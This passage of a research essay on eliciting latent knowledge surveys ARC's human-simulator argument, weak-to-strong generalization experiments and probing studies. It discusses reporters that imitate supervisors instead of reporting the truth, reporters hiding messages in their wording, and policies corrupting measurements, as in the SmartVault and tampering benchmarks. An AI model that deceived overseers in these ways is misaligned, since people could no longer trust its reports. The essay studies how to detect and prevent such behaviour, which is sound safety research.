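If imitation is easier than honesty, engineers might try rewarding a property that only honest answers seem to have. Imagine two predicted futures in which the camera images and the actions look the same, but a thief has taken the diamond in only one. The simulator must answer the same way in both, while the translator gives different answers. Many entrants in ARC's contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

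The Alignment Research Center answered with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the outcome of a random choice. Suppose a person who saw the pictures would think a theft 10 percent likely. The reporter turns some digits from the predictor's state into a number between 0 and 1 and reports a theft if the number is below 0.1. Its answers now vary between futures that look the same, but the variation is unrelated to whether a theft took place. The random choice almost never matters on training questions that people can answer confidently, so the reporter still fits the labels.

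In the invented figures, the random choice might add 20 bits to the simulator, bringing its total to 1,020, which would still be far below the 2,000 needed to translate from an alien predictor. If an experimenter finds that a model's answers depend on internal information beyond the visible evidence, the experimenter still has to check that the answers vary with the truth.

A stricter proposal rewards answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help the second system little, but a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. ARC gave prizes to versions that restricted such hidden messages, because defeating those versions requires the further pessimistic assumption that the reporter can encode its message in facts the evidence leaves open, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

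### Where the cost argument could fail

The argument models training as comparing finished reporters and keeping the shortest. In the comments on *A problem and three ideas*, one reader objected that counting bits makes sense for choosing from a list of models, but gradient descent moves through parameter space in small steps. Another replied that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, is equivalent to a Gaussian prior over them. If that prior has standard deviation σ and is centred on the starting parameters, a change of length *d* takes *d*²/(2σ² ln 2) more bits to encode than no change.

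The reply assigns distance a penalty in bits, but distance is still different from description length. A rule that can be stated in one sentence may require large changes to a network, and the effects of a small change may take pages to describe. Christiano and colleagues use the squared size of the parameters as a rough measure of complexity in their pseudocode, but note that it is probably not the most realistic choice.

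The difference between a reporter's length and the adjustment needed to learn it matters most in fine-tuning, where training starts from a model that already computes many things. If a small adjustment lets the model output a feature it already computes, the model can easily learn to report it, even if specifying that feature from scratch would take a long description. Measuring how large an adjustment each reporter needs would test the cost argument more directly than estimating each reporter's length.

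Translation also might not get harder as capability grows. If the concepts people use are good for predicting the world, capable predictors may converge on them, and the two alien rows of the table would never apply. ARC considers this possible but also thinks models may become less comprehensible as they pass human abilities. Even if translation does get harder, a real network might reach the crossover late. ARC offers a caricature in which a method that works on tidy Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters still works on messy networks of up to 10¹², because most of a messy network's parameters don't belong to any single model of the world. Shared concepts would not prevent borrowing, since the simulator in the second row needs fewer resources even though translation is easy.

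Engineers could instead train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The translator would then need only a few human concepts, while ARC expects the simulator to need most of the human model even to answer one question. A reliable reporter for one question could also help train a general reporter, which would have to give the same answers to that question. But translating even one concept can take more computation as the predictor grows. The simulator may also need less computation than ARC assumes. It could come close to a casual onlooker's answer by checking whether the picture shows a diamond, which requires hardly any of the human model. Narrow questions therefore help most when the labels come from a careful supervisor, whose answers such a crude rule would fail to match.

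The most promising way to avoid a reversal is to build up the translation from an alien predictor in small steps. Several entrants in ARC's contest proposed training a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with a reporter adapted from the one before. The first predictor is simple, so its reporter should be honest, and each later reporter needs only a small update. In the invented figures, translation could grow from 300 bits to 2,000 in 34 updates of 50 bits each. Each update would take fewer bits than switching to a simulator, whether the switch took 1,000 bits or 150. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers similarly believe that a model honest early in training will stay honest, because changing its behaviour would take a larger update than preserving it.

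The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally new way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, a predictor that had tracked moving objects might begin to track individual cells too, and average the two forecasts with little weight on the new one at first. The predictor's output would change smoothly, but the honest reporter would suddenly need a complete second translation. If that translation took 1,200 bits, a human simulator for the new method might take only 1,000, and far fewer if the reporter could reuse an existing model of a human. ARC expects the result to be a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and imitates people about the rest, depending on how the predictor represents each fact. Such a reporter could answer every test question honestly if the tests covered only what the predictor knows in the old way.

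## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

According to the cost argument, a model will copy its supervisor if the supervisor's errors are easier to learn than the truth. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published a large set of relevant measurements in December 2023. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model much weaker than its student, and used questions whose answers they knew, so they could count how often the student repeated the supervisor's errors.

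### The set-up and its measure

In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, then had this weak supervisor label a fresh set of questions. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to estimate how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. All the models began as base models from the GPT-4 family, with no training beyond pretraining, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In ELK's terms, pretraining makes the student a predictor, and fine-tuning turns the same network into a reporter.

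The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor gets 700 right, the student 770, and the model trained on correct answers 840. The PGR is then 70/140, or 50 percent. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative one.

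PGR does not show how many errors the student copied. The next table divides these invented totals according to whether the supervisor was right.

| Model | Right answers where the supervisor is right (700 questions) | Right answers where the supervisor is wrong (300 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the supervisor | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 665 | 105 | 770 |
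| Model trained on correct answers | 670 | 170 | 840 |

The student recovers half the gap but still gives the supervisor's wrong answer on 195 of the 300 questions. The model trained on correct answers also gives the supervisor's wrong answer on 130 of the 300, because the questions are hard and each has only one wrong answer. Only the difference of 65 suggests that the student learned errors from its supervisor.

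### Language, chess and reward modelling

The researchers converted 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, to yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best move, and reward modelling for ChatGPT, in which it must predict which of two replies a human rater preferred. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts.

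| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | As students grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Fell |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

The chess result gives the least reason for optimism. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, but these record the moves people made, which are often not the best ones. The right answers were therefore probably less available from pretraining than answers to simple science questions. Training on faulty labels from very weak supervisors even made some large students perform worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. But the chess students made five passes through the data with no early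 stopping, while the language students made two and stopped when their agreement with held-out weak labels was best. Longer training gives a student more opportunity to learn errors, so the lower PGR on chess may have little to do with how salient the truth was.

The reward modelling result is hard to interpret as evidence about honesty. The "correct answer" in this task is the human rater's preference, so a perfect model would predict human judgments perfectly, which is close to what ARC calls a human simulator. A low PGR here means that the student failed to recover a concept its developers wanted. That is a bad result for training on weak labels, but it doesn't mean that the student failed to report latent knowledge. The same caution applies to the sentiment and ethics datasets, whose answers also come from human judgment.

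No single change to the training helped on every task. Burns and colleagues had the supervisor train a slightly larger model, which trained a larger one, and so on up to the final student. This improved PGR considerably on chess, only a little on language tasks, and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT dialogues, without the raters' preferences. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, presumably by making the relevant concept more salient.

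The largest improvement on language came from a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. It replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9. At first the target is 0.2. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, where the 1 treats the student's answer as a definite "yes", and training pushes the student to disagree with its supervisor. This method raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the supervisor and student were close in size.

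The confidence loss reinforces the student's existing answers, which were usually true on these datasets. If the student tended to imitate the weak model's labels instead, the same loss would strengthen that imitation. EleutherAI describes a similar risk, that a student retrained repeatedly on its own labels might converge on whichever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

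Two further tests suggest that the truth was salient in the language tasks. In the first, the largest models were given five correctly answered examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, and they came close to the accuracy of fine-tuned models on many tasks. In the second, the researchers used correct answers to train linear classifiers on the models' internal activations. These classifiers averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original model, compared with 82 percent for full fine-tuning on correct answers. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, they reached 78 percent. Training on faulty labels had made the truth easier to read from the network, even though the student's own answers were less than 78 percent accurate.

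### How much the students copied

Students did learn some of their supervisors' errors. In the reward modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data once. The student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions, rather than memorizing examples after many repetitions, as in ordinary overfitting. On the language datasets, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the end of training, but this can't be done in practice because it requires the correct answers.

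How often the students agreed with their supervisors also suggested copying. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. In the invented example, that would be 70 percent of the time, but the student agrees on 665 + 195 questions, or 86 percent. Burns and colleagues consistently found high agreement in all three kinds of task, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

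However, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones in language, chess and reward modelling, which favours the optimists. This trend is compatible with the overfitting, because a large student can learn more of the supervisor's errors as training continues and still finish with fewer of them than a small student.

The trend does not establish that imitation becomes harder with size, because larger students know the right answer to more questions and so would disagree with more of the supervisor's errors even if they could imitate it just as easily. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit one another's errors, at least with fairly little data, and cite earlier studies in which networks failed to match another network's predictions despite having enough capacity. Both explanations could be right, but they lead to different forecasts.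 If a student became good at imitation, difficulty with imitation would no longer protect it from copying the supervisor's errors, but a more salient truth still might.

### Making the errors easy to copy

Burns and colleagues separated the two explanations to some extent by changing the errors while keeping the questions the same. In the cleanest version, the supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers whose inputs were a mid-sized model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features, and it hardly improved on the supervisor.

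They then replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate. The student became much more accurate than its labels, because it had no pattern of errors to learn. They also combined the two kinds of error by flipping some of a 300-feature supervisor's predictions at random. The student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, since it removed the noise but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

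The structure of the errors also mattered in full fine-tuning. The researchers built several sets of labels with identical accuracy, placing the errors on random questions, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the questions where a well-trained model was most or least sure of the right answer. PGR varied enormously between the sets. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, a pattern that is very easy to learn, students overfitted to them much faster than to a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well its student will generalize.

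In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating a word from the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80 percent to 4.6 percent with the confidence loss, although a few tasks still showed real gains with that loss.

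This is the most direct support in these experiments for the view that easy imitation could undo benign generalization. The questions and the models' knowledge of the answers were the same, so a salient truth was not enough to keep the models honest once imitation became trivial. But reading an opinion from the prompt is far easier than working out what a person would believe about an unfamiliar case. The test covers only the extreme where imitation is trivial, and it leaves open how easy imitation must become before models stop answering honestly.

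None of these label sets matches ARC's setting, in which people label easy cases correctly and cannot label the hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested that setting separately. In chess, they trained models only on puzzles that people find easy, with the correct moves as labels. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Here again, imitation need not be the cause, since a model can lose accuracy on hard puzzles simply by adapting to easy ones. On the language datasets, large models trained only on easy questions often did well, though accuracy usually improved when harder questions were included.

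### What the experiment leaves out

The test that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt makes the worry about imitation saliency more concrete. A future student that already has a good model of its human supervisors will start much closer to having their answers available than OpenAI's students did.

Pretraining leakage is a separate concern. If the pretraining data included answers to the test questions, fine-tuning on weak labels may do little more than select which kind of familiar answer the student gives.

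Burns and colleagues tested the effect of leakage in a small experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were classifiers attached to DINO models, which learn to represent images without human labels, so their pretraining had not included the test's category labels. The researchers trained these classifiers on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000.

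| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet. A student can therefore do better than its supervisor on a task whose answers it never saw in pretraining. The stronger student was more accurate but had a lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher.

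The experiment removes only part of the problem. People invented the categories, such as breeds of dog, because they can see the differences, and a model that learns to represent photographs is likely to represent those differences too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about knowledge that is hard to express in human concepts. Imitating the weaker model also remains difficult. Each student was a linear classifier on fixed DINO features, and there is no evidence that such a classifier could reproduce AlexNet's particular mistakes.

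### Why a student can outperform its supervisor

Several theoretical papers explain the gain by what the student is unable to learn. In Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student has a fixed way of representing its inputs and chooses, from a set of functions of that representation, the one that comes closest to the supervisor's labels. Closeness is measured by average squared difference. The set must be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members, and it must include the true answer. The main theorem then states that

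student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem, which can be illustrated with points on a plane. If the truth is at (0, 0) and the supervisor is at (3, 4), the supervisor's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. A student that can reach only points on the horizontal axis settles at (3, 0), the one nearest to the supervisor. Its squared error there is 9 and its misfit with the supervisor is 16, which add up to 25. The student avoids only the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot express. If it could reach every point on the plane, it would settle at (3, 4), where its misfit would be 0 and its squared error would be 25, the same as the supervisor's.

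Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. Their theorem implies that greater capability can help or hurt a student, because a more expressive student is more likely to be able to fit both the truth and the supervisor's errors. The results on the GPT-4 family suggest that the benefit outweighed the harm on language tasks, at the model sizes and amounts of data that OpenAI tested. The theorem gives no reason to expect this to continue. It also doesn't identify a size at which the benefit should stop outweighing the harm, because the misfit depends on how the student represents the questions and not only on its size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a similar bound without requiring the set of functions the student can learn to be convex or to include the truth.

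A student can also outperform its supervisor without any information the supervisor lacks. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A supervisor trained on noisy data with too small a penalty fits some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct part of the resulting error. Suppose a true coefficient is 1 and the supervisor's estimate is right on average but has a variance of 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0.5. A student that shrinks every such estimate by a third has an expected squared error of (1/3)² + (2/3)² × 0.5 ≈ 0.33. In this model, the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was below the best value.

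This mechanism would produce a positive PGR without eliciting any latent knowledge. Moniri and Hassani also describe a mechanism that is closer to what ELK needs. The task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks, and the supervisor can learn only the easy part. If the student learned the hard part in pretraining, it can retain that knowledge while learning the easy part, and which task to do, from the supervisor's labels.

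If the gain came mainly from smoothing, stronger regularization should have helped OpenAI's students. Burns and colleagues tried heavier weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and restricting fine-tuning to simple changes in each layer. None of these produced a significant improvement. They attribute this to the students already being bad at imitating the labels, which left little imitation for regularization to prevent. They expect regularization to matter more when a student can fit its supervisor's labels well.

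EleutherAI describes the same competition in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, because the heuristics also explain the errors. The student can still end up closer to the truth because it starts with a higher prior probability on it. As in the earlier calculation of the evidence from label errors, enough labels can outweigh that advantage, so a student that considers the supervisor's exact behaviour as a hypothesis should eventually converge on imitation. But a large student can consider far more hypotheses than its small supervisor and still lack one that exactly matches the supervisor's mixture of habits.

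*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) finds that a student can outperform its supervisor, even when both have the same capacity, if the number of labels falls in an intermediate range. The student trains until it fits its labels completely, with no penalty or early stopping. With too few labels, it learns too little of the task, and with too many, it has enough information to reconstruct the supervisor, including its errors. Under some conditions, the favourable range splits in two or extends to every number of labels smaller than the number of parameters.

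They then give the student more features than the supervisor. The gain now depends on whichever is scarcer, features or labels. If features are scarcer, extra labels do no harm and may help. If the student has features to spare, the gain depends on the number of labels, and too many destroy it. A developer who kept enlarging the student would eventually reach this second case, which would be another reason to follow ARC's suggestion of training on fewer labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) observed the same pattern when training language models on other models' outputs: beyond a certain point, more labels brought the student's advantage towards zero, even with a large gap in capacity.

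Most of these results concern linear models, or networks in which only the last layer learns. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) criticizes earlier work for this and for assuming particular differences between the two models' features. In these theories, a student that can fit its supervisor's errors, and has enough labels to do so, should end up imitating it, but the theories can't be used to determine how close a given language model is to that point. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) conclude that, under their assumptions, training on weak labels and having a model refine those labels both leave some error that no amount of data removes, while an ideal but impractical procedure would do better.

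### Replications and systematic errors

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student did better than the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test). This is consistent with OpenAI's result, where the confidence loss also had little effect for models of roughly these sizes.

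EleutherAI also tried discarding the labels that disagreed most with simple classifiers trained on the student's activations, and replacing labels with those classifiers' predictions. Both methods did worse than ordinary training on weak labels. The team suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. If so, these datasets offer little opportunity to find better methods.

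Later work shows that overfitting to weak labels is a practical problem in harder tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports significant overfitting in strong students on mathematics and attributes it to their ability to fit wrong labels. Removing the wrong labels left a less useful set of questions, and students trained on it generalized poorly to hard questions. Improving both the labels and the questions raised PGR on two mathematics benchmarks, to as much as 100 percent for some models.

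Other researchers let the student avoid labels that are likely to be wrong. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the student. They trained a classifier to recognise questions that the student could answer itself, and used the student's own answers for those. This did better than competing methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the weak teacher's internal states to estimate whether each label is correct. In several domains, students trained only on labels predicted to be correct performed nearly as well as students trained on correct answers. Each student could then teach the next, with further gains at each step.

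These are strong results on tasks with an answer key. Their relevance to ELK depends on how the filter is trained. A predictor of correctness needs some labels that people know to be right or wrong, but the most important questions in ELK are ones where nobody can tell. The filter would therefore have to generalize from checkable labels to uncheckable ones, which is the same problem ELK already poses. This version might be easier, since recognizing an unreliable supervisor can take less knowledge than answering the question.

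Human errors are likely to be harder to deal with than random ones. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) notes that mistakes in unreliable supervision tend to be systematic, because they tend to come from failures of reasoning or from social biases. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, systematic errors were the ones that students retained. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a case where some groups are under-represented in the data and the supervisor relies on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. A bird classifier might learn to recognise the water behind the birds. The paper analyses when the student can still outperform such a supervisor. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong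 labels, and this substantially improved on ordinary training. OpenAI's team had tried the same loss without selecting examples and seen no benefit.

To check whether their choice of supervisor matters, Burns and colleagues proposed having eight- or nine-year-old children label questions for the strongest available models. EleutherAI's replication and the filtering in *Trust Functions* both take their labels from a smaller model instead. Children's mistakes would be a better test of imitation saliency, because a language model's training data contains a lot about what children believe and very little about Qwen1.5's errors.

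## Probes and trained readers of a model's internal states

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments were whole networks retrained to give new answers. ARC's reporter is a separate part that reads the predictor's internal states. The closest thing to it in current research is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model's layers compute while processing a text. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability. It can do very little computation, so if it separates true statements from false ones, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to tell them apart.

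Many writers try to say true things, so a model trained on their text can predict it better by tracking what is true. Even a crude probe might then find the truth. Probing experiments therefore test the premise that truth is salient in current models. They bear on the other premise, that imitation is hard, only if the probe could have found a different source of answers, such as someone's stated opinion or the model's own false output.

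### Searching for truth without labels

A year before OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researchers subtract the average activations of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimizes

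[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes indecision. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers tried both and kept the more accurate one.

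Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the CCS probes were 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for probes trained on correct labels. The truth was also easy to find. CCS sometimes worked well after training on a single pair of texts, and an even simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), reached 70.1 percent by picking the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most.

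Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the probes on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Its activations therefore seem to have held information about the right answers that its outputs did not reflect. UnifiedQA may have been confused by an unfamiliar format instead of imitating the wrong answers, since a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect.

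The original case for CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can use any yes-or-no property of the questions and still be consistent. For example, a probe could track whether a question has more than ten words. If it outputs 1 and 0 for the two texts made from each long question, and 0 and 1 for the two made from each short one, its loss is exactly zero. Many different probes can therefore reach zero loss, and which one training finds depends on inductive bias, as it does for reporters that fit all the labels.

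They then tested what these methods learn in practice, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews. The correct answer was whether the review was positive. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. PCA, a clustering method and many of the CCS probes detected the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion.

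In a third test, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Its examples showed her classifying topics correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

Supervised probes worked well throughout, so the models still represented the truth in a form that could be found using labels, but it was no longer the most prominent feature. Salience therefore depends on what else varies in the data, and the first experiments succeeded partly because little else varied in their datasets.

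It is less clear that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result in the second test by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the one earlier in the prompt. They also worry more broadly that a model may contain features for other people's beliefs, and that these features would satisfy any consistency condition that the truth satisfies.

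### Models with planted errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice", but followed a rule that produced the errors if it contained "Bob".

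| Question | Rule for Bob's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Did this person write this book? | Yes if the first name is right |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Testing on Bob's prompts shows which it learned, because there a truthful probe has to disagree with the model's output. In the test closest to ELK, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

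The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, the best type of probe scored 0.79. A probe that learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best type therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89 percent.

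These results support the premise that truth is salient, and they go further than the CCS experiments because the model had learned to give a particular wrong answer. The benefit also grew with the base model's capability, contrary to the predicted reversal.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best accuracy on the type of question it was trained on. This rule doesn't use any answers from Bob's prompts, so a developer could apply it too.

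CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it was trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15 percent when it was trained on all the questions. Adding the hard questions made it worse, perhaps because they introduced other differences for the probe to find, even though a method that needs no labels should in principle benefit from seeing cases that people can't label.

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether probes would imitate a supervisor. Fine-tuning introduced Bob's errors, and each follows a rule that fits in a sentence, so Bob is a far simpler supervisor than a person with a whole picture of the world. Training also gave the probes no incentive to imitate him, because their labels were correct and a probe that applied Bob's rule to Alice's questions would have got many of them wrong. The alternative to reading the truth was reading the model's forthcoming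 output, which a human simulator would not need to use. The same fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth easier to find than in a model that had learned only Bob's errors.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used a set-up closer to the SmartVault. As Mallen and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained models to predict several proxies for an outcome, much as the vault's predictor forecasts camera images. They then trained probes and fine-tuned models to predict the outcome itself, using only examples in which the proxies were accurate. The measurements differ from the truth when the proxies are misleading, so the set-up tests whether a reporter will track the outcome even though the measurements are an easy substitute that fits every training label.

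Mallen and colleagues caution that nobody had fine-tuned these models to know the true outcome, which makes them less like a capable system under human supervision. A failure might mean only that the model didn't know what had happened. Roger and colleagues recommend that follow-up work train a policy, a system that chooses actions, and measure success more directly. Training a policy would add pressure to corrupt measurements, as the vault's search does in ARC's story.

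*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer et al., 2023) compared ways of extending oversight to domains that are hard to measure, and found that truthfulness and instruction-following often failed to generalize. These failures count against the claim that current models always generalize benignly, but they aren't evidence that the models simulate their supervisors, because a classifier can fail on new data for many other reasons.

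### When something else is more salient than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) argues that the usual test datasets are too convenient. Often, no feature in them is more salient than truth, true and false statements are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these conveniences and tested both unsupervised methods and methods trained on easy, correctly labelled questions. Most experiments used 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models with no training beyond pretraining.

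For the first challenge, Canavan and colleagues took grade-school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each, and asked which was right. In some versions, the prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient to the model.

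Some of that loss may be reasonable. A professor's answer is normally good evidence, and the models had no indication that this one was random, so a method that reports the model's best guess should move towards that answer. The result still matters for ELK, because a reporter that defers to a confident authority will fail whenever the authority is wrong. It also fits OpenAI's finding that student models stopped outperforming their supervisor when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

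The next test, which needed no inserted opinion, used statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had a label for political leaning and an unrelated label for accuracy. The methods found leaning when the prompt asked about leaning. When it asked about accuracy, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more closely with the leaning labels. Even the probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger did so. Training on easy truths had not been enough to make the probe track truth on a harder subject. Alternatively, an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the statements are accurate, in which case there was little knowledge to elicit.

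The second challenge matters because sabotage should be rare in the data that developers collect. The researchers gave the models sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99 or 100 percent of the training data was safe, only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers scored above 0.75 AUROC. That probe, which never used this data, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, so here too the truth was easier to read in the more capable model. In mathematics, CCS and PCA did clearly worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training data was right, but at least as well when every solution was wrong.

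The third challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematical claims and intermediate scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation within mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(equal mixture of both).

Suppose the two sets of scores have the same mean and the mathematics scores have a variance of 4. If the opinion scores also have a variance of 4, relative confidence is 2/4, or 50 percent. If they have a variance of 0.5, it is 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Some methods judged the mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a relative confidence of 60 percent, so a user could not have told from the scores which questions had an answer.

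The paper's first idea was to combine the approaches, using unlabelled hard questions to find which concepts are salient in the data of interest and labelled easy questions to rule out the irrelevant ones. The second was to find many salient concepts, ideally including truth, and combine their predictions. Ensembles of 128 or 256 probes handled some of the distracting features better, but neither idea worked reliably.

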